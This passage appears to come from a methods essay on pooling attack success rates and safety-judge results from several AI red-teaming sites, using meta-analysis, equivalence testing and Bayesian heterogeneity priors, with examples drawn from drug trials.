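Chemists and physicists have studied disagreement between laboratories for much longer. In an interlaboratory study, an organiser sends portions of the same material, such as water containing lead, to many laboratories. Each measures it several times by the same written method. International standards distinguish repeatability, the variation between repeated results at one laboratory, from reproducibility, the variation between results from different laboratories. The two are related by a simple sum:

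reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

The official's three results have a standard deviation of 5 points, or a variance of 25. If repeated runs at each site had a standard deviation of 1 point, variation between runs would account for only 1 of that 25. A site that based its error bars on its own repeated runs would greatly understate how far another site's result might be from its own.

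Laboratories often disagree by more than their stated uncertainties can explain, even when they follow the same method. Metrologists, who study measurement, call the excess "dark uncertainty". It corresponds to τ in a meta-analysis, and a large value is a reason to look for what is causing the disagreement.

Proficiency testing checks individual laboratories. Each one measures the material by its usual method, and the organiser compares the result with an agreed value:

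z = (laboratory's result − agreed value) / allowed standard deviation

By convention, a z above 2 or below -2 is a warning, and one above 3 or below -3 calls for action. AI evaluators could test their judges this way on a secret set of transcripts that experts had labelled. If the experts found 10% unsafe and the allowed standard deviation was 2 percentage points, a judge that reported 11% would have a z of 0.5 and one that reported 19% would have a z of 4.5. The organiser should also check individual verdicts, since misses and false alarms can cancel out in the overall rate.

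This comparison doesn't work as well for red-teaming, because a reference model's attack success rate depends on the attackers, whereas a water sample contains a definite amount of lead whoever measures it. If one site finds a much higher rate than the rest, the organiser shouldn't press that site to match the others.

### Standard protocols and independent methods

Sites would agree more often if they all followed one protocol, but they would also share its faults. In the third exercise, four of one agent's ten attempts at a hacking task failed because the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py". In another task, each agent failed all ten attempts. In an attempt that the researchers examined, the agent's virtual machine could not download a file that an ordinary web browser could open. Every site that used the same task files and virtual machine would probably have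 had the same problems.

Teams also find more weaknesses when their methods are independent. Suppose a model has ten serious weaknesses and each of three teams has a 40% chance of finding any one of them. If the teams work independently, they will together find about 7.8 on average, because the chance that all three miss a given weakness is 0.6³, or about 22%. If they use identical methods and always get identical results, they will find 4 on average.

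NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly recommends that evaluators always score responses in a comparable way, with the same criteria and judges, but that how far they standardise prompts and settings should depend on the purpose of the test. An evaluator measuring the most a model can do may need to prompt each model differently, since a prompt that works badly on one model is a poor test of its abilities. The guidance mainly covers automated tests of capability and excludes red-teaming, but the case for varied prompts is even stronger in red-teaming because real attackers don't follow a protocol.

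Sites could therefore divide their budgets between a shared set of prompts, run on both the new model and a reference model, and attacks of their own. Every judge would score the transcripts from both parts. The shared set has to be large enough to detect a difference that would matter to the official, which usually means hundreds of prompts. If an official mainly needs to know whether any team can make the model write working malware, sites should spend most of the money on the independent attacks.

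## Using the test to decide whether to pool

For the official's three sites, the homogeneity test gives a p-value of 0.03. One rule, which statisticians call test-then-pool, is to pool the results when the test finds no significant difference and keep them separate when it does. The rule is easy to follow, but it is most likely to pool when the sites have too little data to reveal a disagreement, and the usual confidence interval is wrong after using the rule.

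### How test-then-pool works

The method comes from drug trials that borrow patients from earlier research. Viele, Berry and colleagues (2014), in *Use of historical control data for assessing treatment effects in clinical trials*, give an example in which 65 of 100 patients responded to the standard treatment in an earlier trial. A new trial will give the same treatment to a control group of 200. Adding the earlier 100 patients would make the control group's rate more precise, provided that both groups have the same underlying rate. The rule has four steps:

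1. Choose a significance level for the preliminary test, such as 10%.
2. Test whether the old and new control groups have the same underlying rate.
3. If the p-value is above the chosen level, add the old patients to the new control group.
4. Otherwise, ignore the old patients completely.

The best argument for this rule is that it's simple and prevents the worst errors of always pooling. A statistician can write it down in a couple of sentences before the trial, and anyone can check later whether the researchers followed it. If the new control group's true rate were 80%, researchers who always pooled would have nearly a 20% chance of declaring a useless drug effective, against a target of 2.5%. The preliminary test would almost always detect a conflict that large, and the researchers would then drop the old data.

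The test often misses smaller conflicts. If the true rate in the new control group is 75%, ten points above the old one, the trial still pools about 40% of the time. The rule also has what Viele and colleagues call "cliffs", where one patient's response can shift the estimate sharply. At the 10% level, the trial pools if between 109 and 149 of the 200 new patients respond. With 108 responses, the estimated rate is 54.0%, using only the new data. One more response leads to pooling and raises the estimate to 58.0%.

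An AI evaluator such as a government institute could use the rule in the same way, adding the developer's results to its own if the two don't differ significantly and otherwise using only its own. The official's problem is harder because none of the three sites has priority. If the test finds a difference, the official has three rates and no rule for choosing among them.

### Why the preliminary test spoils the interval

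In the earlier example of three sites with underlying rates of 3%, 5% and 7%, test-then-pool at the 5% level would combine the results 64% of the time with 200 prompts per site, but only 20% of the time with 570. The sites disagree equally in both cases, so the decision depends partly on sample size. Zhu, Izem and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *Externally Controlled Trials*, a review of methods for borrowing patients. They add that a yes-or-no decision can't reflect how large the difference is, and that a valid analysis has to account for the preliminary test.

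Suppose that an institute wants to know the attack success rate that its own procedure would find with unlimited data. Its result and another site's each have a standard error of 1.5 points. It averages the two if they don't differ significantly at the 5% level, and otherwise uses its own. It then computes an ordinary 95% interval, as if it had never run the preliminary test:

| True difference between the sites | Chance of pooling | How often the "95%" interval contains the institute's true rate |
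|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 95% | 94% |
| 3 points | 71% | 77% |
| 4.5 points | 44% | 73% |
| 6 points | 19% | 82% |
| 9 points | 1% | 94% |

The rule works well when the difference is zero or very large. At 9 points, an institute that always pooled would get an interval that contained its true rate only 1% of the time. The rule works poorly in between, where the difference is large enough to bias the average but too small for the test to detect reliably. Collecting more data moves this problem to smaller differences but doesn't remove it. With four times as many attempts, the 73% would occur at 2.25 points instead of 4.5.

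Even when the sites agree perfectly, the interval contains the true value slightly less than 95% of the time. If the institute's own result is far from the truth by chance, it is more likely to differ significantly from the other site's result. The institute then discards the other site's data, which would have corrected its error. Xu, van Eijk and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *On the two-step hybrid design for augmenting randomized trials using real-world data*. In their design, researchers pool the two sources only if a preliminary test shows that they are similar, and the final test still gives too many false positives when the sources are identical.

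Xu and colleagues offer four ways to correct for this, one of which requires stronger evidence in the final test whenever the trial has pooled. All four are designed to keep false positives at the intended rate when the sources agree, but none does so when they differ. Gao and Yang (2023), in *Pretest estimation in combining probability and non-probability samples*, treat the estimate as a random mixture of the pooled and separate estimates and construct a wider interval that allows for the mixing. Evaluators who use test-then-pool should use an interval of this kind.

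In *Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Extrapolation of Treatment Effects*, Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues (2025) simulated realistic trials, based on six case studies, to compare ways of using results from adults to estimate a drug's effect in children. They found that test-then-pool "often performed poorly" here too, though no method was best on every measure. All of this evidence comes from medicine, but the arithmetic behind the table applies to any two rates.

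### Cochrane's rule on the choice of model

Analysts who have already decided to pool often use the homogeneity test to choose between a common-effect model, which assumes that all sites share one underlying value, and a random-effects model, which allows that value to vary between sites. Deeks and colleagues reject this practice in the Cochrane Handbook, writing that the choice "should never be made on the basis of a statistical test for heterogeneity".

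For the government institutes' corrected maths results, Q and the ordinary chi-squared test gave p-values on either side of 0.10. An analyst who switched models at that cut-off would use the common-effect model after Q and report a margin of about 0.6 points either side of the mean, but would use the random-effects model after the chi-squared test and report about 0.9 points. Choosing one of two nearly identical tests over the other would make the reported margin about 50% wider.

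Switching to the common-effect model after a non-significant test also gains very little. If the estimated variance between sites is zero, the common-effect and random-effects models give the same answer. If it is above zero, the random-effects interval is wider even when the test is not significant, so switching removes the extra width when the analyst is least sure whether it is needed.

Deeks and colleagues do not recommend one model for every review. Many statisticians would choose by whether the studies could plausibly share one underlying value, which usually favours random effects. Others defend the common-effect average as a summary of the particular studies in the analysis, an interpretation that requires fewer assumptions. For AI evaluations, identical underlying values are plausible if several sites ran the same code on the same model, but rarely plausible if each site wrote its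 own attacks.

Whether to report an average at all is a separate decision, and it can depend on the results. Deeks and colleagues advise that an average may mislead if results vary considerably, especially if they point in different directions. If a safeguard halves the attack success rate at one site and doubles it at another, an average effect near zero describes neither site. In such a case, the decision should depend on the size and direction of the differences, not on the p-value.

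### Requiring evidence of agreement

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the sites differ by at least some margin. The analyst may declare them equivalent only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. The equivalence margin is the largest difference that would be too small to matter. ICH requires drug trials to state the margin in the protocol and justify it clinically. It also says that concluding equivalence from a non-significant difference is inappropriate.

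Suppose that two sites each try 500 prompts of their own, with 25 successes (5.0%) at one and 27 or 28 (about 5.5%) at the other. The margin is 2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.05 × 0.95/500 + 0.055 × 0.945/500) = 0.0141, or 1.41 points

An ordinary test divides the difference of 0.5 points by 1.41, which gives 0.35 and a p-value of about 0.72. Under test-then-pool, the analyst would combine the results.

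The equivalence test uses a 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the difference, from about −1.8 to 2.8 points. The analyst can claim agreement only if the whole interval lies within the margin of −2 to 2 points. Here the upper end is above 2, so the data are compatible with a difference larger than the margin and the test doesn't establish agreement.

The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tests whether the difference is clearly below 2 points, and the other tests whether it is clearly above −2. Both p-values have to be below 0.05, and here they are 0.14 and 0.04.

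These sites could not have passed, because even if both had found exactly 5.0%, the interval would have run from −2.3 to 2.3 points. At rates near 5%, each site needs about 640 prompts before any result can establish equivalence within 2 points, and about 2,000 for an 80% chance of doing so when the underlying rates are equal. Two sites with too little data fail an equivalence test, but test-then-pool would usually pool them.

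With very large samples, the two tests can disagree in the other direction. Here are three comparisons with the same 2-point margin, the last two from earlier examples:

| Sites' results | p-value for a difference | 90% interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% and 5.5%, 500 prompts each | 0.72 | −1.8 to 2.8 points | Not enough data |
| 4.8% and 5.2%, 100,000 attempts each | 0.00004 | 0.2 to 0.6 points | Different, but equivalent |
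| 10% (site A) and 20% (site C) | 0.02 | 3.0 to 17.0 points | Different by more than the margin |

Unlike an ordinary test, an equivalence test can become easier to pass when the work is careless. ICH warns that many flaws in a trial's design or conduct make the treatments look more alike. Bad judges have the same effect on AI evaluations. If two sites have true rates of 4% and 8% but share a judge that misses half of the unsafe responses, they will report about 2% and 4%. With enough data, they would pass a test with a 3-point margin even though the true difference is 4 points. Evaluators should check their judges against human labels before relying on an equivalence test.

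### Tying the margin to a risk threshold

The official's limit of 15% suggests a way to justify the 2-point margin. If the underlying rates at all sites are within 2 points of each other, no site's rate can be more than 2 points above their average. The official could then release the model only if the upper end of the pooled interval is below 13%, which is the limit minus the margin. A wider margin would make equivalence easier to show but would also lower the 13% threshold, so the official couldn't get an easy pass just by widening the margin.

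Another way to choose the margin is to estimate the harm it represents. If the official expects 1,000 serious attempts to misuse the model each year, a 2-percentage-point difference means 20 more successful attacks. The official can then judge whether 20 more attacks would change the decision. The estimate of 1,000 would be very rough, but it at least makes the official express the margin in terms of harm.

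ICH also says that the margin in a drug trial should be smaller than the benefit the comparison drug has shown in earlier trials. The same principle makes sense for safeguards. If a safeguard lowers the attack success rate by 5 points and the margin is also 5 points, a site that accidentally left the safeguard off could seem equivalent to one that had it on.

For rare failures, a margin in percentage points can be useless. If the limit is 0.1%, a 2-point margin would treat rates of 0.05% and 1.5% as equivalent, although one is half the limit and the other is fifteen times it. It is better to limit the ratio between the sites' rates, for example to a factor of two, but this takes a lot of data. Even if two sites make the same number of attempts and find identical rates, each needs at least 12 successful attempts for the 90% interval for the ratio to fit between 0.5 and 2. At a rate of 0.1%,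 that means about 12,000 attempts per site.

### More than two sites

With three or more sites, the simplest extension is to require every pair to pass the test. This doesn't need a correction for multiple tests, because a single failure prevents a claim of equivalence. If one pair really differs by more than the margin, that pair has at most a 5% chance of passing.

The drawback is lower power. Two sites with about 2,000 prompts each and equal underlying rates of 5% have an 80% chance of passing the test with a 2-point margin. With three such sites, the chance that all three pairs pass is about 60%. With five, there are ten pairs, so the chance is lower still.

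An analyst could instead require the variation between sites, τ, to be below a limit. This fits a random-effects analysis well, but three sites give so little information about τ that its upper confidence limit will usually be far above any useful margin. With many sites, τ can also be small even when one site differs greatly from the rest, and that site may have the best attackers. Because only a handful of sites test a typical model, comparing them in pairs is more practical.

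### Giving a conflicting site less weight

Pooling can be partial. The simplest partial method is a power prior, which counts borrowed data as if it came from a smaller sample. With a weight of 0.4, Viele and colleagues would treat their 100 earlier patients as 40, with the same response rate.

Suppose site B wants to estimate the rate for its own procedure. It found 30 successes in 200 attempts, and site A found 40 in 400. If B gives A's data a weight of 0.25, A contributes 10 successes in 100 attempts:

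| Weight on site A's data | Combined data | Estimate for site B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 of 200 | 15.0% |
| 0.25 | 40 of 300 | 13.3% |
| 1 | 70 of 600 | 11.7% |

This avoids an abrupt switch between pooling and not pooling, but someone has to choose the weight, and it stays the same however badly the sites conflict. Other methods use the data to set the weight. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* (2021) bases it on the probability that the old and new data are equivalent. A hierarchical model, which HiBayES uses for partial pooling, estimates how much the sites vary and borrows less across sites when they vary more.

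These methods are usually more sensible than test-then-pool, but they don't add information about whether sites agree. Zhu and colleagues point out that estimates of the variation between data sources depend on the number of sources, not the number of patients. Two sites with a million attempts each still provide only one comparison between sites, so the analyst's prior assumptions strongly influence how much the model borrows. Splitting one site's data into several smaller "sites" doesn't help, because the parts are probably more alike than separate sites would be.

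Gradual methods aren't always safer either. Xu and colleagues simulated a trial for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. When the borrowed patients differed from the trial's own controls, a power prior that set its weight from the data inflated false positives by 16%, compared with 10% for the uncorrected two-step test and 6% to 8% for the corrected versions. Fauvel and colleagues found that borrowing usually made little difference to power when they compared methods at the same false-positive rate. An evaluator who wants a much narrower interval needs a good reason, from outside the results, to believe that the sites are measuring the same thing.

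### Rules chosen after the results

A developer that wants to release a model has an interest in a low pooled rate. If it can choose the pooling rule after seeing the official's three results, it has plenty of room:

| Rule | Outcome | Within the 15% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool if p is above 0.05 | Keep 10%, 15% and 20% apart | Not at site C |
| Pool if p is above 0.01 | 12.1% | Yes |
| Exclude site C as an outlier, then pool if p is above 0.05 | 11.3% | Yes |

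Each rule would look reasonable in a report that didn't mention the others. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, a review of borrowing methods, notes that researchers can set the level of the preliminary test according to how confident they are that the data sources are similar. Choosing the level is legitimate before the results are known, but choosing it afterwards lets the developer decide whether to pool. Excluding site C would be just as easy to defend, which is why Deeks and colleagues caution against excluding studies because of their results.

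Chiam, König and Posch (2026) measured the effect of such choices in *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*. They simulated drug trials that could borrow control patients from four or eight earlier trials. The simulated researchers sometimes kept only the earlier trials with low response rates, which makes a new drug look better by comparison. With test-then-pool and new trials of 60 patients, the more flexible kinds of selection exaggerated the drug's benefit by about 2 to 3 percentage points, even though the old and new trials were comparable on average. The preliminary test could not correct this because it used only data from the trials the researchers selected.

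They also reanalysed a real trial of secukinumab, a drug for a form of spinal arthritis, in which 14 of 24 patients responded to the drug and 1 of 6 to the placebo. Using a Bayesian method, they estimated a benefit of 33.5 points when they borrowed from all eight earlier trials, and 44.4 points when they borrowed only from the one that gave the best chance of a positive result.

These are drug trials, and nobody seems to have measured how much AI developers gain from similar choices. But 2 or 3 points would matter for a model near the official's limit. A developer may also have more freedom than a drug company, because it often decides which outside evaluators get access and which results appear in its system card.

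The remedy is to fix the rule and the list of sites before anyone sees the results. Chiam and colleagues recommend setting the criteria for including studies without using their outcomes, disclosing every candidate and the reasons for exclusions, and showing how the answer changes with other plausible selections. For AI evaluations, the official could publish in advance:

- which sites' results will count, and what would disqualify one, such as testing the wrong version of the model
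- whether the analysis will pool results, with which model, and how large a difference would prevent a single average from being the headline figure
- the equivalence margin, if anyone intends to claim that the sites agree

Unforeseen problems will still come up. ICH allows for this in multicentre trials by requiring people to decide whether to combine centres without knowing which patients received which treatment. Similarly, a reviewer of AI evaluations could see each site's prompts, settings and judge but not its attack success rate. If site C had tested an earlier version of the model, this reviewer could exclude the site without knowing whether that helped the developer. Such blinding is impossible when results are already public, and Chiam and colleagues suggest documenting what the decision-makers knew at the time.

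### The costs of pooling and of refusing to pool

If the official wrongly pools the results, a low average can hide one site's serious finding and lead to the release of an unsafe model. Reporting each site's result next to the average reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because people tend to remember only the average.

Wrongly refusing to pool causes problems too. Suppose the true rate is 10% at all three sites, and the official requires the upper end of each site's 95% interval to be below 15%. Site C makes only 100 attempts, so the model would fail there about 55% of the time. If the official pooled all 700 attempts, the model would fail less than 2% of the time. Refusing to pool also gives developers a reason to avoid small evaluators, since every extra site is another chance to fail.

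If the official considers wrongly pooling nine times as bad as wrongly refusing to pool, pooling is worthwhile only when the probability that the sites agree is above 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. A p-value is not that probability. In the example of sites with 200 prompts each, passing the homogeneity test multiplied the odds that the sites had equal rates, rather than rates of 3%, 5% and 7%, by 1.5. Someone who began with even odds would then put the probability of equal rates at 60%, far below the 90% needed.

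For a dangerous capability such as help with biological weapons, nine to one may be too low, and the official should focus most on the site with the highest credible rate. For a minor fault such as occasional rude replies, the two mistakes may be about equally harmful, so pooling on weaker evidence of agreement would be reasonable.

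## Estimating risk when the sites disagree

When the sites clearly disagree, an official still has to say how risky the model is. In a new example, three sites, D, E and F, each make 500 attempts at comparable goals on the same version of a model. They record 10, 25 and 55 successes, or attack success rates of 2%, 5% and 11%. The limit for this model is 10%. Chance can't explain the spread, since the p-value is about one in ten million. What the official should report depends on whether the question is about these three sites, a typical site, the next site or a particular kind of attacker.

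### Four intervals from three results

The simplest method is to add the counts, which gives 90 successes in 1,500 attempts, or 6.0%. The standard error is √(0.06 × 0.94/1,500), or 0.61 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.8% to 7.2%. This is a good estimate of the average rate at these three sites, but not of the rate at a fourth, because the calculation leaves out the variation between sites.

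Weighting the sites by precision makes the estimate worse here. A common-effect model gives 3.9% (2.9% to 4.9%) on the percentage scale and 7.2% (5.9% to 8.8%) on the log-odds scale, and the two intervals don't overlap. Low rates look more precise on the first scale and high rates on the second, so each scale gives more weight to a different site. The sites also have no single underlying rate for either analysis to estimate.

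A random-effects model instead treats the three underlying rates as draws from a wider population of sites. The log-odds scale suits it better, because in percentages its range for a new site would extend below −10%. For s successes in n attempts, the log odds are ln(s/(n − s)), with a sampling variance of 1/s + 1/(n − s):

| Site | Log odds | Sampling variance | Weight, common-effect | Weight, random-effects |
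|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (2%) | −3.89 | 0.102 | 12% | 31% |
| E (5%) | −2.94 | 0.042 | 29% | 34% |
| F (11%) | −2.09 | 0.020 | 59% | 35% |

DerSimonian and Laird's formula gives a τ² of 0.65, so τ is 0.81. A site one τ above the middle therefore has about 2.2 times the odds of a site in the middle. Each site's weight is now 1/(sampling variance + τ²), and the weights are nearly equal because τ² is much larger than any of the sampling variances. The weighted mean, M, is −2.94, which converts back to 5.0%.

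The standard error of M is 1/√Σw, or 0.485. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of M and converting the endpoints back to percentages gives an interval from 2.0% to 12.0%. This interval doesn't account for uncertainty in τ².

The Hartung–Knapp method allows for the uncertainty in τ². It recalculates the standard error from how far the results actually lie from M:

SE² = Σw(y − M)² / ((k − 1)Σw)

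That gives 0.517, not much larger than before. The interval widens mainly because the method also replaces 1.96 with the corresponding value from a t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 4.30 for three sites. The interval now runs from 0.6% to 33%.

Both of these intervals are for the middle of the population of sites. A prediction interval, which is for the underlying rate at one new, similar site, also has to include the variation between sites:

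M ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

With the simple standard error, the square root is 0.94, and multiplying by 4.30 gives a range from 0.1% to 75%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the counts | 6.0% | 4.8% to 7.2% | What is the average rate at these three sites? |
| Random effects, simple interval | 5.0% | 2.0% to 12% | What is the rate at a typical site, if τ² is exactly right? |
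| Random effects, Hartung–Knapp | 5.0% | 0.6% to 33% | What is the rate at a typical site, if τ² is uncertain? |
| Prediction interval | | 0.1% to 75% | What would another site like these find? |

The 5.0% is "typical" in the sense that half of all sites would have a higher rate and half a lower one. If the model is right, the average over all sites would be about 6.5%, because a few sites with high rates pull it up. An official who wants to know how many attacks to expect needs the average.

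Deeks and colleagues warn that people often quote the random-effects mean and its interval alone, as if the interval described how much the studies differ. With many sites, that interval can be very narrow even when the sites' rates are far apart.

### Why three sites cannot pin down τ²

A 95% confidence interval for τ in this example runs from 0.4 to 5.7. A site one τ above the middle would have 1.5 times the odds of a typical site if τ were 0.4, and nearly 300 times the odds if τ were 5.7.

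More attempts at each site would hardly help. If each site made a million attempts and found the same percentages, sampling error would almost disappear, but the official would still have only three rates for estimating how much sites differ. The Hartung–Knapp interval would run from 0.5% to 32%. Nine sites with 500 attempts each, with three sites finding each of the same rates, would narrow that interval to about 3% to 9% and the prediction interval to about 0.9% to 24%.

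The choice of formula for τ² matters much less. Deeks and colleagues report that simulation studies have favoured two other estimators over DerSimonian and Laird's. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) uses the τ² that makes the observed spread most probable, after allowing for the mean being estimated from the same data. It is now the default in RevMan, Cochrane's software. Paule and Mandel's method raises τ² until the weighted squared distances from the mean add up to k − 1, the total that chance would produce on average. For sites D, E and F, REML gives a τ² of 0.74 and Paule–Mandel gives 0.75. With either value, the simple interval becomes about 1.9% to 13% and the Hartung–Knapp interval barely changes.

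For two or three studies, Deeks and colleagues advise calculating both the simple interval and the Hartung–Knapp interval and comparing them. The first is probably too narrow, and the second may be too wide. In one of their examples, three trials all point to a clear benefit, yet the Hartung–Knapp interval includes large harm. They suggest that the simple interval, read with caution, might be the better choice there, since relying on the wide one could mean dismissing an effective treatment. For a safety limit, the official should instead lean toward the wider interval, because an upper end that is too low may lead to the release of a model that should have failed.

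The problem is much worse with two studies, because the multiplier rises from 4.30 to 12.71. *Edgington's Combination Method for Two-Study Meta-Analysis* (Pawel, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two trials of antibiotics for sore throat. Both trials found a clear benefit, but the Hartung–Knapp interval for the pooled odds ratio runs from about one sixty-millionth to more than 250,000.

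The Hartung–Knapp interval can also be too narrow. If three sites all found exactly 25 successes in 500 attempts, their distances from the mean would be zero, so the interval would have zero width. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, examine a correction meant to prevent such results. Here it would give a sensible interval of 3.1% to 8.1%. Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, think the Hartung–Knapp method may be a suitable replacement for the standard one, but recommend reporting more conventional results alongside it.

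Deeks and colleagues encourage prediction intervals when there are about five or more studies, citing simulations by Partlett and Riley (2016) in *Random effects meta‐analysis*. With fewer studies, the interval can be far too wide or far too narrow, so a range of 0.1% to 75% is a poor forecast of what a fourth site would find. It is still useful as a warning against relying on the 5.0%.

Pawel and colleagues study Edgington's method, which avoids τ². For each possible value of the common rate, the method calculates a p-value for how surprising each site's result would be, then adds up the p-values. Its interval widens when the results conflict. For D, E and F it gives 5.0%, with an interval from 2.1% to 10.9%, which is nearly the range of the three results. That is a reasonable summary of these sites, but the method doesn't predict the rate at a new site.

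### A stated prior on τ

A Bayesian analysis adds outside information about how much sites are likely to differ. Röver (2017), in *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package*, sets out the calculation. For each possible τ, the analyst works out the ordinary random-effects mean and standard error, then averages over all of them, giving each value of τ a weight proportional to:

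prior(τ) × √(Πw/Σw) × e^(−Q/2)

Here w is 1/(sampling variance + τ²), Π means "multiply over all sites", and Q is the weighted sum of squared distances from the mean, recalculated with these weights. Everything after the prior measures how well that τ fits the results. The three sites' results fit a τ of 0.9 about 190 times better than a τ of 0.2, but only 4.5 times better than a τ of 3. So the data rule out near-agreement but not very large disagreement, and the probability of large τ values depends mostly on the prior.

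A common choice is a half-normal prior, the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero, with a scale that sets how large τ is likely to be. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, suggest a scale of 0.5 for odds ratios. For single rates they suggest 1.0, because trials are designed to measure a treatment's effect reliably and not the rate in one arm. Attack success rates are single rates, so 1.0 is the better starting point. In the table, the second column shows how far a site's odds could plausibly be from the middle before anyone sees the data:

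| Scale of prior | Site's odds within a factor of | Typical site, 95% interval | New site, 95% interval | Chance that a new site's rate is above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 4% to 8% | 3% to 10% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2% to 12% | 0.9% to 24% | 18% |
| 1.0 | 9 | 1.4% to 16% | 0.4% to 41% | 24% |

The estimate for a typical site changes little, from 5.9% with the narrowest prior to 5.0% with the widest. But the chance that another site would find a rate above the limit is eight times as high with the widest prior as with the narrowest. The narrowest prior is also a bad choice here because its range for new sites excludes the results from both D and F.

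The last column is probably the most useful to the official. Luettgau and colleagues point out that with a threshold of 25%, few people would call a score of 24.9% harmless and one of 25.1% dangerous, and argue for basing decisions on probabilities. An official could decide in advance to refuse release if the chance of a new site exceeding the limit is above, say, 10%. The model would pass with a prior scale of 0.1 and fail with 0.5 or 1.0, so the official also has to fix the prior before seeing the results.

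Medical examples show the same sensitivity. *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis of aggregate data on clinical events* (2025) reports that replacing a very wide prior with a very narrow one shortened the interval by 18.4% with 9 trials but only 5.4% with 54. *Empirical prior distributions for treatment-by-subgroup interaction heterogeneity in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026) uses four large heart-failure trials to test whether a treatment worked differently in women and men. The interval excluded "no difference" only for priors with a scale of 0.1 or less.

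Another example from Röver and colleagues is the closest medical parallel to pooling attack success rates. In four trials of treatments for ulcerative colitis, the share of patients who recovered on a placebo ranged from 6% to 15%. Using a scale of 1.0, Röver and colleagues predicted a rate between 3% and 34% for a new trial. The four trials had 363 placebo patients in total, but they provided only about as much information about the new trial's rate as 21 patients from that trial would.

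Medical statisticians can check their priors against thousands of past meta-analyses. No similar collection of AI evaluations seems to exist, so a scale of 1.0 is an educated guess for red-teaming. *bayprior* (2026) describes software for documenting priors. The software's reports can include the full range of plausible values of τ, which makes the guess easy to inspect.

### Random effects do not remove bias

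The random-effects mean averages what the sites measured, including their errors. Deeks and colleagues explain that it estimates the true average only if the studies' upward and downward biases balance, which is unlikely.

Under-elicitation is an obvious case where they don't balance. Suppose a determined attacker would succeed twice as often as each site's testers did, so the rates should have been 4%, 10% and 22%. The typical rate would then be about 10%, which is at the limit, instead of 5.0%. You couldn't detect this from the results, because doubling all three rates changes their spread on the log-odds scale very little, so τ and the homogeneity test would be much the same.

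The statistical model also treats differences between evaluators' errors as variation in risk. Suppose the true rate is 2% at all three sites and every judge catches every unsafe response. If the judges wrongly flag 0%, 3.1% and 9.2% of safe responses, the sites will report 2%, 5% and 11%. An official who read the prediction interval of 0.1% to 75% as the range of possible risk would be badly misled, because it would be a forecast of what the next judge will report.

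More elaborate statistics can't separate the two once the data are collected. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), an analysis of benchmark results for AI agents, had to combine unstable grading and chance variation between runs into one residual term, because separating them would have required repeated runs and ideally repeated grading. Sites should correct for their judges' errors before anyone estimates τ, so that random effects cover only the differences that remain unexplained.

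### The mean or the maximum

An average suits harms that add up. If the official expects 1,000 attempts a year, split equally among attackers who resemble each of the three sites' testers, an average success rate of 6.0% implies about 60 successes. For a minor harm, the official may need only that total.

Attackers are not a random sample of red-teamers, because they can look for the method that works best and copy it once someone has found it. If site F reached 11% with a technique that sites D and E never tried, the lower rates at D and E measure weaker techniques. Averaging them in makes the model look safer, but F's technique remains just as effective. This is the main reason to use the highest result when estimating the risk of serious misuse.

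The maximum across sites is a flawed statistic because chance pushes it upwards, and the bias grows with more sites or fewer attempts per site. If the underlying rate is 5% everywhere and each site makes 500 attempts, the highest of three results will average about 5.8%, and the highest of ten about 6.5%. With 100 attempts each, the figures are about 6.8% and 8.4%. With ten sites making 100 attempts each, there is an 11% chance that at least one reports a rate above the 10% limit, even though the true rate is 5%.

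Chance has little effect on site F's estimated rate, which exceeds E's by more than three times the standard error of the difference. Partial pooling can correct for this effect, but with REML it lowers F's rate only from 11% to about 10.8%.

False positives are more worrying, because picking the highest result tends to pick the strictest judge. If 6% of responses are truly unsafe, a judge that catches 90% of them but also flags 6% of safe responses would give a reported rate of 11%.

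The maximum can also be too low, because three teams working for a few days may all be less capable than the best real attacker. Even if F's rate is fully confirmed, it can't be assumed to be the worst case.

These objections are good reasons to use the highest *credible* result instead of the raw maximum. Before seeing any rates, the official could require that a site tested the right version of the model, checked its judge against human labels and had a second reader confirm its successes. The interval should also be widened to account for choosing the highest of three results, which for site F changes it from 8.5%–14% to about 8%–15%. That interval includes the limit, so the sensible response is probably more testing with F's methods, regardless of the average.

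### Reporting by site and by attacker

No single number serves every purpose, so the sites' own results should always appear. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, which assesses treatments, already works this way. Pawel and colleagues report that it always shows the individual studies, but usually leaves out the pooled result when it considers the heterogeneity too large. For the three AI sites, a table might look like this, with invented details about testers and checks:

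| Site | Testers | Attack success rate | 95% interval | Successes confirmed by a second reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Automated, using published prompts | 2% | 1.1% to 3.7% | 10 of 10 |
| E | General red-teamers, one day | 5% | 3.4% to 7.3% | 25 of 25 |
| F | Malware specialists, one week | 11% | 8.5% to 14.1% | 52 of 55 |

The rate rises with the testers' skill and time, which may explain much of the disagreement, though three sites are far too few to prove it. If the official excludes F's three unconfirmed successes, F's rate falls to 10.4%, still above the limit. The second reader checked only the flagged responses, so the table doesn't show how many successes the judges missed.

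*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results on every test item, which can show whether each item measures what it should. Item-level results would also let readers repeat the pooling with a different model or prior. For dangerous prompts, sites could release the outcomes and categories without the text.

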